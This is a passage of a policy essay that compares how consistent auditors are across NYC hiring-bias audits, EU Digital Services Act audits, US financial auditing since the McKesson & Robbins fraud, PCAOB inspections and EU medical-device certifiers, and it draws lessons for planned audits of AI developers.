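Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, credits the law with creating a standardized test, even though the law failed to set clear standards for auditors. The test is simple enough to automate, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit company, Eticas, built to do so. They still had problems with data requirements and data reliability, which no formula can solve.

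The formula probably helped most by making mistakes visible. Because auditors reported the same kind of figure for the same groups, often with the counts behind it, Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 firms in one dataset. They found errors, including ratios above 1 and selection rates that didn't match the auditor's own counts. Outsiders would have found such errors much harder to detect if each firm had invented its own measure of bias.

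But a shared formula can give every auditor the same wrong answer. Suppose software scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is above the median. The prescribed method for scoring tools compares those shares, so every auditor who used it would report an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews. The audits would miss this disparity, which has a ratio of 0.25.

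An earlier draft of the rule compared groups' average scores, and the final version compares the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Local Law 144* that neither comparison can reliably detect bias, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but anyone can check their argument with an example like this one. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor may calculate additional measures, but an employer has little reason to pay for one that might make its software look worse.

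### The EU's fixed report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is much broader than a law about bias in hiring. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the act, which include giving users reasons when it removes their posts, assessing risks to society and offering a feed that isn't based on profiling.

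*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach its conclusions with "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Two auditors can need different amounts of evidence to reach that level.

Article 37 also lists what the report must contain, including the period covered, the main findings and any third parties the auditor consulted (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a deadline for them.

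The European Commission added detail in a delegated regulation, supplementary rules that took effect in 2024. It provides a template for the report and requires a conclusion on each obligation. Auditors must explain their methods, but they choose the tests. The platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor can comment on them. Where the act is vague, these benchmarks can differ between platforms. If the act requires a "timely" response to a user's notice, one platform might aim for a day and another for a week, and each could meet its own benchmark. AI developers' safety plans under the Illinois act can differ in the same way.

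Suppose two auditors fill in the same template for a platform that fails to give a reason for 3% of the posts it removes. The first auditor reads the company's policy and checks 25 removals at random. The chance that all 25 include a reason is 0.97²⁵, or about 47%, so this auditor could easily report that everything works. The second auditor checks 1,000 removals, finds about 30 without a reason, and must then decide whether a 3% failure rate deserves a comment or a negative conclusion.

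The kind of test can matter as much as the sample. To check the feed that isn't based on profiling, an auditor could confirm that the setting exists and read the engineers' description of it. A more thorough auditor could create accounts with different viewing histories, turn the setting on, and see whether the accounts still receive different posts. Only the second approach would be likely to reveal a broken setting.

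When two New York auditors report a ratio of 0.78, they have usually done similar calculations, but neither has to say whether that ratio is acceptable. EU auditors who report a positive conclusion have answered the same legal question, though one may have read a policy and another may have tested a thousand cases. The EU's template makes these differences easier to find, because readers can compare how two auditors describe their work on the same obligation. California's AB 1405 and the Illinois act are closer to the EU's approach than to New York's.

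### Comparing audit firms in the EU

The first round of published reports includes EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares these reports on obligations that include offering a feed without profiling. The reports cover the same regulatory period, from August 2023 to June 2024, so the comparison is fairer than one between audits from different years. EY also audited other services, including Google Search, YouTube, Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025).

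Even with a common template and period, the share of negative conclusions is a poor measure of how strict an audit firm is. If one firm reaches negative conclusions on 5% of a platform's obligations and another does so on 15% at a different platform, the second firm may be stricter, or the second platform may have complied less. Comparing two platforms with the same auditor doesn't show how strict the auditor is either, because it may be equally lenient with both.

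The descriptions of the tests are better evidence. If one firm inspected a setting and another tested it on real accounts, their procedures differed even if they reached the same conclusion. But a regulator could learn how often that difference changes the conclusion only if two firms audited the same obligation on the same platform over the same period. Article 37 requires only one audit a year, and a platform has little reason to pay for a second. If the platform hires a different firm the next year, its systems may have changed too.

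## How did financial auditors come to share procedures?

EY and KPMG, which audited several of these platforms, come from a profession that once had much the same problem AI auditors have now. The US Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. A second act in 1934 let the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require audited accounts from listed companies every year. Neither act specified how accountants should check a balance sheet. Time's 1939 article *After McKesson's* described the country's 17,000 or so certified public accountants as "virtually unregulated by law" in their work once they had passed their exams, and their audit methods as "their own".

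Accountants did have some common guidance. During the First World War, the Federal Trade Commission complained that auditors varied widely in how much they checked before certifying a statement, with some examining the books without supervising the stock count. The Federal Reserve Board then published an outline of audit steps, which the accountants' institute revised in 1929. But the outline was only advice, and accountants generally held that no exact procedure could suit every kind of business.

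### The missing drugs at McKesson & Robbins

At the end of 1937, the drug company McKesson & Robbins reported that customers owed it $25.8 million and that it held inventory worth $44.3 million. About $9 million of the customer debts and $10 million of the inventory did not exist, according to a letter that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members after the scandal broke. These fictitious assets made up more than a quarter of the two items combined.

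McKesson's president and his brothers, all living under false names, had allegedly invented a foreign trade in crude drugs. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who stored them until a sales agency found buyers abroad, and the buyers' payments went to a private finance house in Canada. The suppliers, the agency and the finance house were dummy firms that an accomplice ran from outside the company. McKesson's ordinary bookkeepers recorded the false transactions alongside real ones.

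The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They compared the stock sheets with the company's running records, checked prices against invoices and trade journals, and read the agency's contract and a credit report on its parent company. The five suppliers mailed confirmations of how much stock they held directly to the auditors' offices. For the customer debts, more than 700 of which were for crude drugs, the auditors examined invoices and shipping papers and looked for payments after the end of the year, but most of the evidence across these checks was forged.

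But the auditors never inspected the drugs or wrote to the customers. The president had asked them not to. They were also reassured by a guarantee against losses of up to $900,000, about a tenth of the debts that turned out to be fictitious.

The SEC held hearings on whether the auditors had followed generally accepted practice and whether that practice was good enough. The SEC (1940) concluded that the auditors had done roughly what the profession considered mandatory, but without enough vigilance. It also found that inspecting the inventory and writing to customers should have exposed the fraud. Many accountants already did both, but the profession didn't require them to.

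Two competent firms could therefore have audited McKesson by different accepted methods, and probably only one would have caught the fraud. The other could have defended itself by pointing to common practice, as Auditor A could today. If the SEC had asked only whether the auditors followed accepted practice, it might have missed the larger problem, that accepted practice allowed an auditor to certify inventory nobody had seen.

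The extra steps weren't foolproof either. The conspirators had already forged letters from suppliers, so they might have forged replies from customers as well, though a warehouse full of drugs would have been much harder to fake.

### Two default procedures, then general standards

A committee of the American Institute of Accountants reported in May 1939, and the members approved an amended version in September, according to the library record of the institute's *Extensions of auditing procedure* (1939). Auditors would now attend and test the stock count and write to a company's customers to confirm what they owed, wherever this was practicable and reasonable. The institute needed only nine months from the discovery of the fraud because it was making the existing practices of the more careful firms the norm for everyone.

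The SEC considered writing detailed audit procedures for different types of company but left the job to the profession, at least until experience showed that this didn't work. The new procedures were therefore defaults rather than legal requirements. Under *Inventories* (1972), a later professional standard, for example, observing the stock is a "generally accepted auditing procedure", and an auditor who gives an opinion without doing so "has the burden of justifying the opinion expressed". An auditor can still skip the step for a good reason, such as stock in a war zone, but no longer merely because the client would prefer it.

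At their annual meeting in October 1940, accountants also held a session on how the first year of extended auditing procedures had gone, with separate talks on stock, internal controls and customer debts. *Experiences with Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (American Institute of Accountants, 1940) is the transcript. The three AI safety institutes that met every week to compare their math scores did something similar on a much smaller scale.

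General standards took longer. In 1941, the SEC began to require auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) lists the change as an amendment to Rule 2-02. The profession had not yet written those standards down. Its committee published a draft in 1947, and the members approved it in 1948, so for about seven years auditors certified that they had met standards that had no agreed text. Illinois now uses the same phrase for AI auditors, which puts them in a similar position.

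The committee distinguished procedures, which are the acts an auditor performs, from standards, which concern the quality of those acts. The standards of 1948 required training, independence, due care, proper planning, a study of the company's internal controls and enough evidence to support the opinion, but they did not specify how many boxes to count. The American Institute of Accountants issued guidance on particular procedures separately. By 1949 it had issued 24 statements, which it combined in its *Codification of Statements on auditing procedure* (1951).

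Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the securities acts created a profession of company auditors, with independence rules and "documented methodology", and that AI auditing will develop the same way. They run an AI assurance company and would benefit if it did. They are probably right that mandatory audits gave accountants a reason to organize, but the methodology came years after the acts, mostly in response to a fraud that the required audits had missed.

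For several decades after that, the profession largely policed itself. Then the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, almost 70 years after the first securities act. The 2002 act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision that writes the standards for audits of listed companies and can inspect and punish the firms that do them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

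### What the standards fix and what they leave open

Today's auditing standards are far more detailed than those of 1948, but they still mix firm requirements with judgment:

| | What the auditor must do | What the auditor decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Materiality** | Set a dollar amount above which errors matter | The amount |
| **Stock** | Normally observe the count | Which sites to visit and how many items to test |
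| **Customer debts** | Normally confirm them with customers or get other outside evidence | Which debts to check |
| **Estimates** | Evaluate the company's method and its main assumptions | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |
| **Records** | Complete the audit file within a deadline, now falling from 45 days to 14 | How fully to explain each judgment |

An error in a company's accounts is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The PCAOB's standards require the auditor to set a dollar threshold for materiality for the accounts as a whole and lower thresholds for testing individual items, but they don't specify a percentage for calculating them. Many auditors start from 5% of pre-tax profit. In 1999, SEC staff accepted this as a first step but warned auditors not to rely on it alone, because a small error can be material if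 it turns a loss into a profit.

Suppose a company has sales of $200 million and a pre-tax profit of $10 million. Auditor C sets materiality at 5% of profit, or $500,000. Auditor D thinks this year's profit is unusually low, so uses 0.5% of sales instead, or $1 million. Both approaches are common. If the auditors find that the company has overstated its profit by $700,000, C will insist on a correction before giving a clean opinion, but D may not.

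The amount also affects whether they find errors in the first place. Say that each auditor will tolerate errors in the customer debts of up to three-quarters of the overall amount, which is $375,000 for C and $750,000 for D. In one common method, the auditor picks individual dollars at random from the $30 million and checks the invoice that each belongs to. For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad invoice when errors reach the tolerable amount, C must pick about 240 dollars and D about 120. If $375,000 of the debts are fictitious, which is 1.25% of the total, the chances of missing every one of them are:

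C: (1 − 0.0125)²⁴⁰ ≈ 5%

D: (1 − 0.0125)¹²⁰ ≈ 22%

C and D have therefore used different pass marks and different amounts of testing, and both have followed the standards.

Eilifsen and Messier compared the internal manuals of the eight largest US audit firms in 2015 and found that they used very similar benchmarks and percentages for materiality, although no regulator had prescribed those percentages. The manuals are probably similar because auditors share training, move between firms and know that an inspector or a court may ask them to explain their choices. Firms with similar manuals can still make different decisions, because the person in charge of each audit chooses a benchmark and a point within the firm's range.

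Experiments that give auditors identical cases measure their agreement more directly. In 1974, Robert Ashton published a study in which 63 auditors rated a company's payroll controls in a series of made-up cases. The correlation between pairs of auditors averaged about 0.70. That is higher than the 0.54 for agencies that rate corporate responsibility, even though Ashton's auditors could not confer. Two years later, Edward Joyce asked auditors how many hours of work they would plan in response to such cases, and they agreed much less. Auditors could apparently often recognize the same weakness without agreeing on what to do about it. Both studies are old and used simplified cases, so the exact figures may not apply to auditors today.

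Auditors still have trouble applying materiality. According to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Outline 2025 Inspection Priorities*, inspectors planned to examine it that year as one of the difficulties in carrying out audits.

### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits, read parts of the files and interview the auditors. Their most serious finding, published in Part I.A of each inspection report, is that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (PCAOB, 2024) reports this finding for 46% of the audits inspected in 2023, and *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (PCAOB, 2025) estimates 39% for 2024. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives a revised figure of 38% for 2024 and a figure of 23% for 2025, when inspectors examined parts of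 780 audits by 143 firms.

The averages hide large differences between firms. The table combines the PCAOB's figures with those in Ho and Flook, in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deloitte** | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| **EY** | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| **KPMG** | 26% | 20% | 13% |
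| **PwC** | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **BDO** | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| **Grant Thornton** | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| **All inspected firms** | 46% | 38% | 23% |

Shared standards evidently don't ensure consistent quality by themselves. All these firms work under the same standards, but in 2025 inspectors faulted 3 of 64 Deloitte audits and 10 of 29 BDO audits. That gap is very unlikely to be luck. BDO's clients may be harder to audit, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Among the eight mid-sized firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, the share of audits faulted varied even more, from 7% to 100%. Small firms facing their first inspection did worst as a group, with serious findings in about 96% of the audits reviewed.

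Many of the problems inspectors find concern estimates, such as how much of a bank's lending won't be repaid or what a newly acquired business is worth. Estimates require more judgment than counting inventory, and the PCAOB warns that auditors may focus on the client's estimate and give too little weight to evidence against it. But inspectors still find problems with inventory and sales, for which the profession has had shared procedures since 1939.

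### Why 46% isn't the share of bad audits

At the firms it inspects annually, the PCAOB chooses about three-quarters of the audits it reviews because they look risky, such as audits of companies in the middle of mergers or banks with assets that are hard to value. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it makes the results a poor guide to how common those problems are across all audits.

Suppose a firm does 200 difficult audits, 40% of which have serious deficiencies, and 800 routine audits, 10% of which do. In total, 160 of its 1,000 audits are deficient, or 16%. If inspectors review 48 difficult audits and 16 routine ones, they will find about 21 deficient audits out of 64, or 33%. The published rate would then be about twice the true rate.

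The PCAOB also picks some audits at random, which gives a rough check on how much choosing risky audits raises the rate of serious findings. In 2024, it expected serious findings in 19% of its random picks and 37% of its risk-based picks. In 2023, the rates were 39% and 40%, so the choice of risky audits can't explain the high total that year. The published rate could also be too low, because inspectors read only parts of each file and can miss deficiencies elsewhere in it.

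The rate also depends on where inspectors draw the line between a serious deficiency and a lesser one. About three-quarters of the audits inspected in 2024 had at least one deficiency, serious or not, so a small change in what inspectors count as serious could change the headline rate a lot even if the audits stayed the same. According to CAalley, an Indian accountancy site, audit firms have argued in private that rates rose after the pandemic partly because inspectors were picking up minor errors. The firms told the PCAOB that remote work and a lack of in-person training for new staff had also hurt their audits. The PCAOB agreed that the pandemic had affected quality but held senior staff and firm leaders responsible for training and supervision.

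A serious deficiency in an audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. They may be right even if the auditor skipped the stock count. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) lists one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025. The center represents the audit industry, and a company may never discover an error that its auditor missed, but the figure suggests that auditors rely on weak evidence much more often than they give an opinion that is later found to be wrong.

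Inspection results show how often a second set of experts, reading the first auditor's file, thought the work fell short of a shared standard. They don't measure agreement between auditors, because two firms could both collect too little evidence and give the same clean opinion. Nobody has inspection results like these for AI auditors yet, and the new state laws don't set up routine inspections that would produce them.

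### A weaker inspector?

The fall to 23% came while the PCAOB was in trouble. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The PCAOB still inspects firms but punishes fewer of them. In 2025, it completed 28 cases about audit performance before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

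Demetrios Logothetis, who became PCAOB chair in February 2026, has called changing the inspections his top priority. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he wants inspectors to use the firms' assessments of which clients are risky, which could let inspectors review more audits. Deficiency rates after such a change may not be comparable with earlier ones. The change would also give the firms some influence over what inspectors review, which the PCAOB's 2024 update said they did not have.

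The CLS Blue Sky Blog article doubts that the four largest firms improved as much as the 2025 figures suggest. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, when the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. The article puts the odds of a fall that large by chance alone at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the firms may have persuaded the new board or the SEC to remove findings before publication. One hint is that the board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025 but spread the dates over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. The article admits that this is speculation, because the review process is secret.

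*The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, a post on the accounting blog Going Concern, notes that the PCAOB's new board wasn't in place during the 2025 inspections. The board is therefore less likely to have pressured inspectors in the field, but it did approve the final reports. EY attributes its inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

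Rates also fell sharply at mid-sized US firms, from 52% to 18%, so favoritism toward the four largest firms can't fully explain the decline. Among foreign members of the global networks, the rate rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which counts against the idea that inspectors became lenient across the board. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a rise elsewhere too. In a 2025 survey covering 52 jurisdictions, the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding had grown since 2022. Some real improvement in the US seems likely, but outsiders can't tell how much, because the same body sets the standards, applies them and publishes the results.

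### How far the parallel holds

Financial auditors had two advantages in 1939 that AI auditors lack. They had fairly well-developed accounting principles to judge companies against, although these needed decades of further work. They also had common kinds of records to check, some of them held by outside parties. A sale leaves an invoice, a shipping document and a record of payment, and the customer keeps its own record of the debt. An auditor can therefore write to the customer and compare its record with the company's. If a developer reports that its model can't help someone build a biological weapon, no outside party holds a matching record, so the auditor has to run an experiment.

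Financial errors can also be measured in a common unit, money. Auditors C and D disagree about the threshold, but both can add up the errors they find and compare the total with the company's profit. An AI auditor might find that a developer finished one safety test late, skipped another and gave too many employees access to a model's weights. AI auditors have no agreed way to add these deviations together, so two of them could have more trouble than C and D in deciding whether the deviations are "material", as the Illinois act requires.

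AI systems also change faster than the things financial auditors check. Counting stock works about as well now as in 1939, so the profession could refine the procedure over decades. A set of hacking tasks used to test AI models may be too easy for the newest ones within a year. A body that wrote default procedures for AI audits would have to keep revising them, or auditors would end up following a widely accepted standard that no longer detected much.

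The parallel is closer for the parts of an AI audit that concern a company's conduct. If a developer promises to test every model before release, its auditor can look for dated logs, computing bills and messages from the outside experts who took part, and can write to those experts directly. McKesson's auditors relied on papers the company supplied and on confirmations from firms it secretly controlled. An AI auditor who accepts the developer's own summary of its tests takes a similar risk, even if the developer is honest.

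This history gives some reason to think that default procedures need not take decades. Agreeing on general standards and setting up an outside inspector was slow, but the two most important procedures became the norm in nine months, because many accountants already used them and the institute had the standing to make the others follow. Some AI testers already do what Auditor B did, including testing models without their refusal training and allowing many attempts. But AI auditors have no institute with comparable authority, and California's legislators removed the commission that might have filled that role.

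## How uneven were Europe's certifiers of medical devices?

The EU has decades of experience with something like California's plan, in which a public authority approves the auditors and mostly leaves the auditing to them. A company that wants to sell a hip implant or a pacemaker in Europe must first get a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private firm. Each notified body needs approval from an authority in its own country, but its certificates are valid throughout the EU. A patient in Spain can therefore receive an implant that a Slovak firm certified for a Chinese manufacturer.

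Until recently, three directives from the 1990s governed this system. The manufacturer chose its own notified body, as AI developers in Illinois will choose their own auditors. The notified body then judged the device and the factory against broad legal requirements. Harmonized standards, optional technical standards recognized by the EU, supplied some of the detail. If a manufacturer's quality system followed the relevant standards, the notified body had to presume it met the legal requirements. Otherwise, the notified body had to decide for itself what was good enough.

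The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) reports that national authorities and manufacturers saw major differences in how thoroughly the certifiers, called notified bodies, examined clinical evidence, and in whether they made surprise inspections or checked products. The notified bodies acknowledged these inconsistencies. These are reports from people in the system, not results from having several notified bodies assess the same device. The BMJ complained that patients and doctors had no access to the evidence behind a certificate, so outsiders couldn't make that comparison either.

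### Eight visits to an implant factory

The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). In 2010, French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind.

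PIP had hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) says that the firm visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder later told police that his staff had hidden the evidence before inspectors arrived.

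Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. For example, a factory that sells 50,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 15 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 4 tonnes of the approved gel, and it had little in stock, it must be filling some implants with something else. PIP might have forged its invoices too, as McKesson's managers did, but it would have had to forge many of them.

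The directive allowed a notified body to make unannounced visits, examine devices and read business records, but the court held that it did not generally require any of these. So a more suspicious firm could have done all three while TÜV Rheinland did none, and neither would have broken a general rule about procedure. A notified body did have to be alert, and if it came across evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. This duty helps less than it seems to, because a firm that looks at less is less likely to come across such evidence.

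Judges disagreed about whether the eight visits were adequate. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while the German courts that had ruled by then found it not liable. One German appeal court considered regular announced visits sufficient as long as nothing aroused suspicion. A French appeal court sided with TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but another found it negligent in 2021.

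The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also inspected PIP. In 2000, it examined the company's production of saline implants, a different product, and then sent a warning letter about its manufacturing practices. The FDA was working under its own rules, so the comparison between the two auditors is imperfect, but the letter suggests that an inspector could find serious problems at the company.

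### A hip implant that didn't exist

In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested notified bodies with an invented metal hip implant, modeled on one that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. Posing as representatives of a Chinese device company, they approached 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes one meeting in Seoul.

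The reporters stated in their file that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, and Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices* reports that the implant passed anyway. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions provisional approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. A representative of one notified body told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

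The newspapers imitated an unscrupulous manufacturer, who would ask around until some notified body was encouraging. Their test does not establish that two of the 14 bodies would have certified a dangerous implant, because asking for a quotation is very different from completing an assessment, and a provisional approval is not a certificate. The newspapers were also looking for a scandal.

That kind of search makes even modest inconsistency dangerous. Suppose each of 14 notified bodies independently has a 10% chance of approving a particular unsafe device. If a regulator picked one at random, the device would probably fail. But the chance that at least one of the 14 would approve it is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. Since one certificate lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the European market, patients get only as much protection as the most lenient body the manufacturer can find provides.

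### Assessing the assessors

The EU responded mainly by supervising notified bodies more closely. Maxwell's *Much ground already covered by joint assessments of EU notified bodies* reports that national authorities began voluntary joint assessments in January 2013. Experts from the European Commission and other countries join the national authority when it examines a notified body, so a lenient authority has to explain itself to colleagues who don't share its habits.

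Later that year, the Commission made joint assessment part of the rules for designating notified bodies. It also limited each designation to five years, and an authority considering a renewal could watch the notified body carry out an audit. Watching an audit is a good idea because auditors may not follow their notified body's written procedures, even if those procedures look fine.

In a separate recommendation, the Commission addressed the gaps that the PIP case had exposed. It asked notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, check a recently made device against the approved design, and trace its critical materials. These steps were close to a common procedure, but the recommendation wasn't binding.

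The number of notified bodies fell from more than 70 in 2012 to 51 authorized under the newer rules by October 2025. Citeline's *More EU Notified Bodies Bite The Dust* describes a continuing decline under the old directives. These totals don't show how many bodies lost their authority because of a joint assessment. Some may have merged or decided that the work was no longer worthwhile, and a body that lost the right to certify hip implants but could still certify wheelchairs would remain in the count.

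The Medical Device Regulation replaced the directives on devices. The EU adopted it in 2017 and began to apply it in May 2021. It made several things compulsory:

- Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. This is less often than the 2013 recommendation, but it is binding.
- Manufacturers can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.
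- For certain high-risk devices, a panel of outside experts can give an opinion on how the notified body evaluated the clinical evidence.

The second rule makes it harder to do what the undercover reporters did, though a manufacturer can still ask for several quotations. The third rule provides something close to a second opinion, but the panels had issued only 31 opinions by the time of the Commission's evaluation.

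National authorities and the Commission have also published more than 100 guidance documents. One of them, the MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022), sets out how authorities and joint teams should assess notified bodies. Only about 40% of respondents to a public consultation thought the guidance made the law clearer.

### What still differs

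The European Commission concluded that notified bodies had not reached the consistency that the 2017 rules were supposed to achieve. More manufacturers said that practice had become less uniform than said it had become more uniform. Their view deserves some caution, because unhappy manufacturers had more reason to respond and a manufacturer may call a notified body inconsistent when it has only become stricter.

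In most cases, certifying both a product and its manufacturer's quality system takes 13 to 24 months. This range doesn't measure inconsistency by itself, because manufacturers and notified bodies each account for about half of the time, and a heart valve should take longer than a syringe. All notified bodies publish their fees, but most don't use the common template, so their prices are hard to compare.

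Differences in the evidence that notified bodies demand matter more for safety. When a certificate expires and the manufacturer needs a new one, some notified bodies read a limited set of documents, while others do almost as much as they did the first time, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026). Two manufacturers with the same device and the same record could therefore face very different examinations.

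The authorities that supervise notified bodies are inconsistent as well. The number of problems they raise when assessing an applicant varies significantly between countries. Designation has taken an average of 1,041 days, although the most recent applicants needed about 745. The national authority and the notified body handle the two longest steps without the joint team. After designation, each national authority monitors notified bodies using its own procedures, and the evaluation attributes some of the differences among notified bodies to this. Joint assessment has probably affected which bodies are designated more than how they work afterward.

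No major safety crisis is known to have occurred since the new rules took effect. But this is only weak evidence that notified bodies now catch fraud like PIP's, which went undetected for years.

The Commission's regulation of May 2026 addresses the administrative differences between notified bodies. From February 2027, a notified body will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the quality system, 90 days to assess the product and 20 days to decide. If the audit and product assessment run in parallel, the total is 170 days. The count pauses while the manufacturer answers questions, up to four times in each assessment, so the process will often take longer. Notified bodies must also publish how their actual times and costs compare with their estimates.

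Most of these rules standardize time and price. The regulation also directs notified bodies to focus on certain information when they renew certificates, such as changes to the device and experience since it went on sale. But a notified body can meet every deadline and still accept much weaker clinical evidence than its competitors do, and the deadlines may even encourage this leniency.

### The 2025 reform proposal

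In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a larger overhaul, mostly to reduce costs. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year. Part of the plan would make notified bodies more consistent. Joint teams, which now mainly assess these bodies at the start, would help monitor them at least every two years. Notified bodies would have a stronger duty to take part in their own coordination group, and national authorities would help settle disputes between them and manufacturers. The Commission could also set the fees that notified bodies charge.

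At the same time, notified bodies would check less. For many low- and medium-risk devices, they would examine the technical file of one representative product. They could replace some factory visits with remote audits, and could visit every two years instead of every year if there were no safety issues. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, though notified bodies would review devices periodically.

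They would also make unannounced visits only when they had a specific reason, which would bring back part of the problem in the PIP case. TÜV Rheinland had no obvious reason to suspect PIP, partly because it had never looked at the records or the implants. Routine surprise visits are useful because they don't depend on the auditor already knowing that something is wrong.

National governments liked the idea of more uniform oversight. But the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, notes that several governments questioned the cost of joint teams and the division of work within them. Several were also wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications.

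The European Parliament's health committee has since backed a version of the proposal that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Health ministers agreed on a common position on December 8, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing firms, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. Its members would also lose work, but the PIP case makes the warning somewhat more credible.

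### One audit for five countries

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States take a more prescriptive approach. Under their Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved organization audits a manufacturer once, and the regulators of all five countries can use the report. This would be hard if every auditor worked differently, so the program specifies what auditors examine and in what order.

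The audit begins with the company's management, then covers matters such as complaints, design and production, and ends with purchasing. For each part, the program lists numbered tasks and shows how they connect. For example, a cluster of complaints about leaking pumps should affect which designs and production records the auditor examines next. Auditors still choose their samples and decide whether what they see is acceptable.

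The program also grades faults on a scale of 1 to 5, using rules that an international group of regulators published in 2012. The starting grade depends on two questions:

| | **First time** | **Repeat of a recent fault** |
|---|---|---|
| **Indirect effect on the device, such as poor staff training** | 1 | 2 |
| **Direct effect on the device, such as poor control of production** | 3 | 4 |

The auditor then adds one point if the company has no written procedure for the task, and another if it released a faulty device outside its own controls. The maximum score is 5.

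Suppose a manufacturer ships infusion pumps that failed a leak test, and it has no written procedure for handling such failures. Rules for handling faulty products directly affect the device, so a first lapse in them starts at grade 3. The missing procedure raises the grade to 4, and shipping the pumps raises it to 5. A single 5 requires the auditor to alert the regulators within five working days.

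Without these rules, one auditor might have called the problem "minor" and another "serious", and it would have been hard to work out why. Under the rules, auditors can still disagree, but it has to be about something specific, such as whether the company had a procedure. If a second auditor decides that the company had an adequate procedure and the real problem was an untrained employee, the fault starts at 1 and rises to 2 because the pumps left the factory. The same events then get a 5 from one auditor and a 2 from the other because they disagree about the underlying failure. The grading also doesn't affect whether an auditor notices the problem.

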